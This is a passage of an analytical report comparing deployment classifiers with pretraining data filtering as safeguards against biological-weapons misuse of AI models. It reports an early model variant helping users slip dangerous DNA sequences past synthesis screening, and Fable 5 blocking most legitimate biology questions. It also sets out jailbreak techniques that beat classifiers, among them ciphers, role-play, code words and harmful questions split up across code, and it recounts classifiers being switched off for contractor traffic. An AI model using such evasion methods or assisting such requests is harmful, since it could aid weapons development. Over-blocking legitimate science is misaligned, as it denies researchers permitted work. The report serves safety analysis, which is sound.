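This process underlies Wei's claim that classifiers are easier to update than a filter. If a new threat appears, the developer can revise the list, generate new examples and retrain a small model, whereas changing what a filter removed requires another round of training for the large model. The research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), presents the classifiers' flexibility as a main advantage.

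Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing a prototype for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most or all questions in a domain. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that got detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation. Adding it cut the success rate of the 10,000 generated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and increased computation by 23.7 percent. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get past this version and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants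 got answers to all eight, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a long computer program and ask the model to reassemble them. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, so that its answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

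These attacks make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that harms the answers even less.

They first replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run. They then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, so the exchange classifier had to check only about a tenth of the traffic.

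In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the signals Claude produces internally as it writes. Because Claude has already computed these signals, the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

| System | Computing cost compared with 2025 design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
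|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The clearest improvement is the drop in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4 traffic, which is consistent with 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent, or about 0.8 percent.

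Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. The company reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the 2025 design refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, so the new system's refusal rate is only about a third lower. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is more robust is also weak. Testers found only one high-risk jailbreak in it, and that jailbreak did not work on all eight questions. But they made 198,000 attempts, fewer than on any other system, and at the two-stage system's rate that many attempts would have produced only about two high-risk jailbreaks.

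Ordinary testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A determined expert may therefore succeed even when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak.

### What the classifiers cost biologists

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is about one request in 2,000. Most people never ask Claude about pathogens, though, so a biologist could be refused far more often than that. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

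The launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed how serious this drawback can be. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and released it with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flagged a question, an older, less capable model, Opus 5, answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that legitimate and harmful work can look alike. The scientists who developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, started by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

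Wei had rejected broad filtering partly because it would make models much less useful for science. Anthropic's output safeguard on Fable 5 had a similar effect on biologists' work, but the company could change it after release. Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it announced that biology questions were now going to the older model about 85 percent less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still going there, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

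Guarding outputs also allows exceptions for particular customers. Anthropic lets some users with a legitimate need use models without these classifiers. A developer can't do this as easily after filtering the pretraining data, because the model lacks the knowledge those users need.

A developer that monitors its service can also learn from attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. But Anthropic had also originally planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks with more powerful classifiers, and by February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results were not actionable enough.

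### Safeguards that were switched off

A deployment classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that a large amount of traffic had not passed through the company's classifiers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

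A software flag intended for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many used screening that could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

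Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Constantin reports that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, and that all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests of the models. This is fairly reassuring about what the contractors did, but Anthropic could not have known it at the time. The gap was still open when its February 2026 risk report listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low.

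In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points to another case from the same document, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get unrestricted access to a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz shares the company's main worry about the contractor platforms, that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think it quite likely that they had bypassed them without a jailbreak.

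Filtering isn't vulnerable to this kind of mistake, because a model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge on every platform. It is unclear how much that would have helped here. If Wei is right that narrow filters have little effect, a filter Anthropic was willing to use would have left the contractors with a model nearly as capable.

Refusal training can fail without anyone switching it off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests that the biosecurity group ran before OpenAI released the model in November. One test asks a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA manufacturers use. With the biological classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one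 before helping, but the method it gave could still work on a dangerous one.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and a week later OpenAI supplied new versions for testing. The updated variant refused every request even with the classifiers off. Every variant with full production safeguards blocked the requests both before and after the update, so users of the finished product would not have encountered the original problem. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, since attackers may get past the classifiers and developers may turn them off for trusted customers.

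## What filtering costs in compute and engineering

Wei did not list computing cost among Anthropic's reasons for deciding against filtering. That cost is small and fairly easy to estimate, even though a developer that filters has to check trillions of tokens before training on them. Labelled examples and trial runs cost more.

### Estimating the computing share

When a language model reads a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so reading takes about two operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations as reading. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, derives the same figure.

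A data classifier only reads, so:

- scanning cost ≈ 2 × classifier parameters × tokens scanned
- training cost ≈ 6 × model parameters × tokens trained on

If the developer scans exactly the text it trains on, the token counts cancel, and the ratio of scanning compute to training compute is the classifier's size divided by three times the model's size. With the same classifier, a model ten times larger reduces this ratio to a tenth of what it was. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, but for a model like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, including it would add only about 4 percent to the training compute.

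### The 6.9-billion-parameter case

*Deep Ignorance* used ModernBERT-large, which has about 395 million parameters, as its classifier. Running it over all 550 billion tokens would have taken an estimated 1.9 percent as much compute as training. But a blocklist sent it only 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of annealing documents. If those documents were of average length, the classifier processed about 47 billion tokens, which would have taken 0.16 percent as much compute as training.

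O'Brien and colleagues report 0.83 percent of training compute, about five times as much. Most of the difference comes from building the filter, which their figure includes. Generating synthetic examples with a Llama model took about half of the filtering operations, having Llama label web documents took another 17 percent, and training the classifier took 2 percent. Scanning took the remaining 29 percent or so, which is about 0.25 percent of training compute.

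That is still more than the formula's prediction of 0.16 percent, and the real gap is wider. The team measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token in training instead of six, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. Dividing by this larger amount of training compute lowers the prediction to 0.12 percent, half the reported figure.

Longer documents could explain a twofold gap, since a long document has more chances to contain two blocklisted terms. But the reported numbers fit documents of average length almost exactly if scanning takes 4.16 operations per parameter per token, half the 8.32 for training. The team therefore seems to have assumed that scanning uses half as much compute as training, when under the usual rule it would be about a quarter. If the flagged documents were twice as long as average, the reported figure would still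 be about right.

### Operations and chip-hours

The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. A full training run took about 15,632 chip-hours, roughly five days on 128 chips. Filtering therefore used 18 percent as many chip-hours as training.

The two measures differ so much because a count of operations ignores the time chips sit idle. At the speed they reached in training, the chips would have needed only about 38 chip-hours for the scanning, but a small classifier can't keep a chip that busy. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, reports that the large version read 46,801 tokens per second on long texts. At that speed, the flagged text would take about 280 chip-hours, only about a tenth of the 2,880. The chips probably sat idle for much of the run while ordinary processors searched some 500 million documents for blocklisted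 terms. The operation count excludes that search, which O'Brien and colleagues think takes extremely little compute.

Anyone renting chips pays for idle hours too, so 18 percent is closer to what this filter would have cost them. But a more efficient pipeline could cut that figure substantially. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes running a classifier over 15 trillion tokens of web text to find educational pages, which took 6,000 H100 hours. That is 13 times as much text per chip-hour as O'Brien's team processed, even though every document went through the FineWeb classifier. At that rate, 550 billion tokens would take 220 chip-hours, or 1.4 percent of the training run.

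Choosing data can take a noticeable share of the compute used to develop a small model. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), on models with under a billion parameters, reports about 6,800 chip-hours for choosing data and 38,600 for training, so choosing data took 15 percent of the total. The data was selected for quality rather than safety, and most of the selection time went on estimating how much different data influenced the model, which takes much more compute than scoring each document once.

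### A frontier-sized run

Leading developers rarely disclose their models' sizes, so an estimate for them needs assumptions. Suppose a company trains a 500-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which Penedo and colleagues consider enough text for a model of that size. Suppose also that it uses the same 395-million-parameter classifier and that a blocklist flags the same 8.42 percent of the text.

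| Model trained | What the developer scans | Scanning operations | Training operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Everything | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9% |
| Same | Flagged text only | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.16% |
| 500 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Everything | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.026% |
| Same | Flagged text only | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.002% |
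| Same | Everything, with a 70-billion-parameter classifier | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.7% |

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed for training. If this model used 40 billion per token, scanning all the text with the small classifier would take 0.33 percent as much compute as training. The last row of the table suggests why Chen and colleagues found a large model too expensive to run over a whole corpus, though a company could afford to run one on flagged text.

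Filtering's share of compute is also small when measured in chip-hours. At the efficiency O'Brien's team achieved, the 500-billion-parameter model would take about 31 million chip-hours to train. Their slow filtering run, scaled up to 15 trillion tokens, would take about 79,000 chip-hours, or 0.25 percent of the training total.

One commenter on Wei's post estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. At the same efficiency, that implies about $1.60 per chip-hour, so the large training run would cost about $50 million and the filtering about $126,000.

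A company might scan more text than it trains on. FineWeb, the dataset Penedo and colleagues built, contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic cleaning and 15 trillion at the end, so scanning for hazards early would take more than twice as much compute as scanning last. A developer that already labels its documents can add a hazard label with little extra compute. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI used a half-billion-parameter model to label 24 trillion tokens of web text in 12 categories, including subject and quality. This took 512 AMD chips about a week, or some 90,000 chip-hours, and a thirteenth label would have added little to that.

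### Labelled examples and the blocklist

Building the classifier took a lot of work, even though O'Brien's team started with papers that experts had already chosen for WMDP. Nearly all the examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss hazardous content in lectures, news and exam questions on the web. The team therefore had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also had Llama judge about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged.

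The team had a language model extract terms for the blocklist and then check that each one was relevant to biological risk. The team then kept only the 6,178 terms for which hazardous papers made up at least 40 percent of the occurrences. In a test that included web documents, the list caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

All of this covered only biology. A company that also wants to remove chemical, radiological and nuclear material needs examples of each, and few people are qualified to label them. Essential AI estimates that developers usually need weeks to months to build a classifier that finds nearly everything on a subject, because they have to inspect its output by hand, add examples and retrain it several times.

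*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that developers might be able to spend less on labels. The researchers removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that a token-level classifier could learn from rough labels while a document classifier could not. Even a poor classifier worked well if they lowered its threshold and trained the model with enough compute. But they were removing medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters.

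### Choosing a threshold

A developer can measure a classifier's accuracy on labelled documents with little compute, but has to train models to find out how a filtering threshold affects the finished model. Chen's team learned this when the two-step filter that used their most accurate classifier failed to lower scores on CBRN questions. O'Brien and colleagues did little tuning and acknowledge that more work might have improved the results.

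Trial runs can use more compute than the scan. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models while designing FineWeb, using an estimated 80,000 H100 hours, 13 times what their classifier needed. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) puts one trial, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, at about 1,200 H100 hours. The team cut this to about 110 by starting from a model they had already trained and testing new data in a short final stage of training.

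Shortcuts like this are less useful for hazard filters. A short final training stage tests only the data used in that stage, and a model already trained on hazardous text can't show how it would have turned out without it. Very small models don't help much either, because they have too little knowledge for a filter to make a measurable difference. The token-filtering researchers tested their method on medical knowledge because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

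A careful company might therefore train ten pairs of models at the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. That would take about 313,000 chip-hours and cost about $500,000 at the price above, which is four times the cost of the scan but only 1 percent of the cost of the large training run.

### Replacement text, languages and images

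If a filter removes 8.42 percent of 15 trillion tokens, the developer has to find about 1.3 trillion more or repeat some of what is left. This isn't a large loss by the standards of ordinary data cleaning. Penedo and colleagues designed quality filters, three of which together removed about 22 percent of tokens. But a hazard filter removes a disproportionate amount of good biology text, which is much scarcer than web text in general. Someone has to find and check harmless documents on the same subjects to replace it.

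O'Brien's pipeline also worked only on English text. Its blocklist would miss most of the same terms in Russian or Chinese, and its classifier was trained on English documents. A company with a multilingual model needs terms, examples and tests for each major language. The models in the study didn't handle images, so the team didn't have to check diagrams, scanned pages or video. A word search finds nothing in these formats until other software has extracted the text.

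Synthetic data needs checking too. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, and if those models learned from unfiltered data, their text can reintroduce the knowledge that filtering removed. Even a few such documents might matter, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that models that learn efficiently may pick up a subject from a handful of mislabelled examples.

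### Mistakes found late

The largest possible cost is having to train the model again. If a company discovers after pretraining that its filter missed an important body of text, it can't rely on unlearning to fix the problem, and a new run on the assumptions above costs another $50 million and delays the release. A mistake confined to the annealing data takes much less compute to fix. In *Deep Ignorance*, annealing used one-eleventh of the tokens, so repeating it would take about 1,400 chip-hours. Because annealing was so short, *Deep Ignorance* could test six combinations of filters, including no filter, with four long pretraining runs.

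Removing too much is also easier to fix than removing too little, because the developer can train the finished model further on the removed text. A company worried about discovering problems late therefore has a reason to filter strictly and restore material afterwards, though it would have to pay for the extra training and test the model again.

### Comparison with deployment classifiers

A developer mostly pays for a filter once per training run and can reuse much of the work in later runs, as OpenAI did when it applied GPT-4o's filters to gpt-oss. A deployment classifier instead adds to the cost of every conversation. In Anthropic's 2026 design, it adds about 1 percent.

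A classifier that adds even 1 percent to the compute of running a model soon uses more than a scan of the training data. A 500-billion-parameter model needs about a trillion operations to process each token, so the classifier adds ten billion. After about 1.2 trillion tokens, it has used as many operations as scanning all 15 trillion training tokens with the small classifier. A service with 100 million daily users, each accounting for 1,000 tokens a day, would process that many tokens in 12 days.

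A closed developer that filters would still want deployment classifiers, because users can supply the missing information, so it would pay for both. The running cost of classifiers is also easier to bear in one respect, because it grows with use and usually with revenue, while the developer pays for filtering before it knows whether the model will sell. The comparison hardly applies to an open-weight developer, because other people run the model.

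### Who can't afford it

Stella Biderman told Fortune that the expense and slowness of this kind of research are a barrier for most academic and nonprofit groups, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources. The pretraining contract for *Deep Ignorance*, for example, came to $476,000. The cloud company CoreWeave donated chips for developing the filters, and the team ran its retraining attacks on a British research cluster. O'Brien wrote in early 2026 that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study how filtering scales with model size but lacked the computing power.

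These groups struggle mainly to afford pretraining, especially for the second model needed for comparison. Many of them can afford to scan text. On EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues say that falling chip prices and better tools are making pretraining research more practical, and the token-filtering researchers trained their largest models on just eight chips.

The scan, ten pairs of trial models and $200,000 of labelling (roughly what WMDP cost) would add up to about $830,000, less than 2 percent of the budget for a $50 million training run. Staff time, more languages and images could multiply that several times, and a company with that budget could still afford to filter. But a startup that builds on somebody else's open-weight model would have to pay to train a new model from scratch, because the original developer has already finished pretraining on the unfiltered data.

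## How much science and medicine a filtered model loses

A well-funded developer can afford to filter, so its harder problem is how much useful science the model would lose. Anthropic staff have given accounts of this loss that seem to conflict. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported removing CBRN text from pretraining data without a significant drop in scores on ordinary chemistry and biology. A few months later, Wei wrote that an adequate filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of both subjects.

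### Why weapons knowledge and ordinary science overlap

People who make vaccines learn to grow microbes, purify them and keep them stable, and someone making a biological weapon would need many of the same skills. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses vaccines to illustrate that a developer risks misuse by releasing a model with such knowledge and gives up the benefits by withholding it.

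According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmless and hazardous science use the same technical terms, reaction equations and notation for genetic sequences. A language model therefore represents them in much the same way in its early and middle layers, and the representations differ mainly in the deeper ones. The paper is about removing knowledge from trained models, but the shared vocabulary is also a problem for a blocklist or small classifier used to filter pretraining data.

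*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes a benchmark of 542 expert-written prompts in three tiers. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, open risky biomedical research to verified researchers, and let everyone use ordinary and borderline biology. A data filter can only keep or remove a document, so a developer that filters has to make the same decision about the middle tier, risky biomedical research, for all its users.

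The trade-off is worse because hazardous text is rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is hazardous, and a classifier catches 98 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million documents, it removes 980 hazardous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The harmless documents it removes are those that most resemble weapons text, so many will be about virology or toxicology. Raising the classifier's threshold keeps some of these but lets more hazardous documents through.

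### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues first compared several ways of recognising CBRN text. The method that needed the least compute measured how often a document mentioned names from a list of hazardous items. FastText, a simple, fast text classifier, learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs were typical of harmful documents. Another method needed more compute and used a "canary" model that specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably resembled that text.

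The other classifiers were based on a constitution like the one behind Anthropic's deployment classifiers. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions to classify each document. Another was a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on labelled examples.

Sonnet narrowly beat the small model on the synthetic test documents, but these were very different from the pages in a web crawl. The harmless documents were Claude's answers to MMLU questions on chemistry and biology, and the harmful ones were answers that a version of Claude without refusal training gave to WMDP questions. Each document answered a single exam question, whereas a real web page might combine the history of a nerve agent with first-aid advice.

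This may be why models did slightly better on CBRN questions when Sonnet rechecked the flagged documents than with no filter. Rechecking can only return documents to the training data, which would explain a weaker filter but not a score higher than with no filter. Chance may explain part of the increase. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is hard to define in written instructions, and that a model trained on examples can learn distinctions the instructions leave out.

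Adding the list of names to the small classifier didn't consistently help either. The team read some of the documents the classifier flagged and found the kind of information they wanted to remove. They couldn't learn from this check what the classifier had missed.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without filtering, and measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP. They tested harmless ability on MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, and mathematics, and measured how well the models predicted code and prose.

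The team varied the threshold to see how much harmless ability the model lost with each reduction in hazardous knowledge. At the threshold they chose, the WMDP score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent and no other score dropped significantly. Across the range of thresholds, filtering didn't seem to hurt four of the five harmless abilities. The mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others.

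### A third of the score, or three points

Chen and colleagues describe this result as a 33 percent reduction. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the filtered model scored 5.8 points above it. The difference of 2.9 points is a third of 8.7. Both scores have a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction is between about 28 and 39 percent.

The same calculation for *Deep Ignorance* gives a larger effect, although O'Brien and colleagues used only the biology questions that had survived their screening.

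| Models compared | Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Fall in points | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 42.97% | 35.37% | 7.6 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | 42.97% | 33.99% | 9.0 | 50% |

If we assume that a model can answer some of the questions and guesses on the rest, the unfiltered model in Anthropic's experiment could answer about 12 percent without guessing, and the filtered one about 8 percent. Meta's Muse Spark, which scored 88.4 percent on the biology part of WMDP, would be able to answer about 85 percent without guessing.

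The models in Anthropic's experiment therefore had little hazardous knowledge for a filter to remove. They probably didn't know much advanced chemistry or biology either, so the lack of a significant drop in those subjects is less reassuring, because the models had little to lose. Although the experiment is good evidence that a classifier can lower the hazardous-knowledge score more than the other score, it doesn't tell us much about what a pharmaceutical company would lose if a leading model had gone through the same filter.

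### Reconciling the experiment with Wei's account

Any explanation for Anthropic's more pessimistic later conclusion is an inference. One possibility is that the later work used larger models. A larger model knows more ordinary biology and may work out some of what the filter removed, so the developer would have to remove more to get the same protection.

Published experiments on model size don't clearly support this. Roland and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on the removed subjects but stayed close on the retained ones.

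But as models grow, filtered ones can fall further behind unfiltered ones and still become more dangerous. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that as models grew, those trained without viral proteins still got better at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins, though they improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered models. A developer that compares filtered and unfiltered models would conclude that filtering works better at larger sizes, but one that sets a fixed limit on its model's ability would see the filtered models getting closer to that limit.

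Harder tests could also explain the difference. WMDP tests factual knowledge, which a filter removes. Planning a project or working out why an experiment failed depends more on general reasoning, which a narrow filter leaves intact. If Anthropic later tested these skills, it could well have found that only a very broad filter made much difference.

The best explanation is that the two accounts had different aims. Chen and colleagues looked for a threshold that reduced hazardous knowledge without noticeably harming anything else, and accepted whatever reduction resulted. Wei asked what it would take to make a model truly unhelpful for building weapons, and how much science would be left. The same classifier could produce Chen's encouraging result at a lenient threshold and Wei's discouraging one at a strict threshold.

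### What exam scores leave out

Multiple-choice questions let a model pick the correct answer from a list, which a scientist with a failed experiment can't do, so OpenAI also uses other kinds of tests. For its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a life-science research model, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols so that the model had to supply the answer itself. It also asked scientists with doctorates to write down 52 protocols they had used and invent three realistic mistakes for each. The resulting questions test practical know-how that isn't available online.

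More recent tests are closer to research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test, based on 21 results that academics had not yet published, in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that proteins designed by the company's general-purpose models showed evidence of binding to five targets in the laboratory.

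A filtered model and an unfiltered one could have the same MMLU score and perform very differently on tasks like these. The difference could also be small, if most of the work depends on reasoning and on papers the model can look up. The models that Chen's and O'Brien's teams trained were probably too weak for such tests to show anything.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of filtering on medical knowledge more directly than exam scores do, though still roughly. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. A weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then measured how well each model predicted articles it had not seen.

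Both filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one on history, geography and culture, because they spent more of their training on those subjects. The weakly filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one on medicine, chemistry and environmental science taken together, even though its filter had left those articles in. Learning biology apparently helps a model with related subjects. The strictly filtered model did even worse. Shilov and colleagues averaged the related subjects, so the result doesn't isolate medicine, and predicting an encyclopedia article is very different from advising a doctor. Removing all of biology is also much cruder than removing only text about weapons.

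Filters for protein models can be more precise. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data, prediction error on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats. Error on viral proteins rose by roughly 0.4 nats in a model with 650 million parameters.

Filtering appears to do almost no harm to science here only because the researchers counted every loss on viral proteins as a success. A vaccine laboratory would count many of those losses as harm. The largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations fell hardly at all for the influenza family but fell most for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, so an HIV researcher would have lost a useful tool.

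Developers also have to compare these losses with the help scientists lose when deployment safeguards block harmless questions. In October 2026, one Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the harmless prompts in SecureBio's benchmark. By early November it answered about 57 percent, so losses from safeguards can shrink within weeks.

### Putting other biology in place of the removed text

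The simplest way to limit the damage is to replace the removed documents with harmless ones on similar subjects, as O'Brien recommends. Chen and colleagues made up for what their filter removed, but they don't describe choosing biology text in particular.

A model improves on the subjects covered by the text that replaces the filtered documents. The Wikipedia models improved on history and geography because they were trained on more of both, but those gains would be of little use to a biologist. Replacing hazardous biology with harmless biology maintains the model's general knowledge of cells, proteins and disease, but it can't restore the specific knowledge that the filter removed, such as a technique that vaccine makers and weapons makers both need.

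### A second model for vetted scientists

O'Brien proposes to address that remaining loss with a retrained copy for registered scientists. Almost everyone would use the filtered model, which might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate in the sensitive fields. The copy would learn from the removed documents and other dual-use material.

The reasoning is that few people need dual-use knowledge for their work, while most of the risk comes from the general public. The proposal also relies on a filtered model's ability to learn the missing material later, which critics usually cite as a weakness of filtering. Under the proposal, the developer retrains the model and controls who gets access to it.

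Roland and colleagues tested this approach on models with 800 million parameters. They trained a base model on general text, then trained separate copies further on virology, computer security, nuclear physics or a rare programming language. They mixed general text into the extra training to help the copies keep their general abilities. The specialised copies did about as well as models trained from the start on the right mixture of data. Training all five versions (four specialised and one general) from scratch would have taken five times as much computation.

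Specialised text made up only 1 percent of the data in that test, and restoring a large part of virology might be harder. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well in later training than in pretraining. The developer also has to run a separate model for a small group of users, which is inefficient, and protect that model from theft because it has the dangerous knowledge.

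### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Another group of methods would produce both versions in a single training run. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed one of these, gradient routing, in 2024. It controls which parts of the model each kind of document can change, whereas in ordinary training every document slightly adjusts all the parameters. Hazardous documents mostly change a reserved part, which the developer can set to zero after training to remove much of the hazardous knowledge.

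Shilov and colleagues developed a version that treats documents in one of three ways. Documents labelled as hazardous adjust only the reserved parameters. For some documents known to be harmless, it switches the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other documents train the whole model.

The main attraction of gradient routing is that it can cope with missing labels. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it. With gradient routing, once the reserved part of the model has started to specialise in a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject tend to change the same part, and the developer later deletes what the model learned from them.

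Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than the strict filter did. The resulting model kept more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strictly filtered model, but less than the weakly filtered one. The method also slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6 percent, which adds much more computation than scanning the data with a small classifier.

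Roland and colleagues developed the removable groups of neurons in a project between AE Studio and Anthropic. The developer can switch each group on or off separately, so four groups give 16 versions of one model. When half of the training data had no labels, this method also removed knowledge better than filtering. The filtered model predicted the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 percent of its training. The model with its removable groups deleted did only as well as an ordinary model at 60 percent. That is still a lot of remaining ability, although in small models much of it reflects general skill with language.

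These methods could also let a model keep more ordinary science, because a missed document does less harm, so the developer has less need to over-filter. The developer of an open-weight model could delete the sensitive parts before releasing the weights.

These methods can't determine which knowledge is hazardous, though. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Both teams mainly measured how well their models predicted text rather than testing directly for dangerous abilities.

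*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping all of the knowledge, so that no science is lost, and controlling when the model uses it. The model learns to refuse hazardous questions unless the developer's software puts a special marker at the start of its reply. Users who paste the marker into their own prompt still get a refusal. But the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and Chen and colleagues had already objected to related methods because jailbreaks might still bring such knowledge out. The marker would also do little to protect an open-weight model, since anyone running it can add the marker to the start of the reply.

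### GPT-Rosalind and the value of biology

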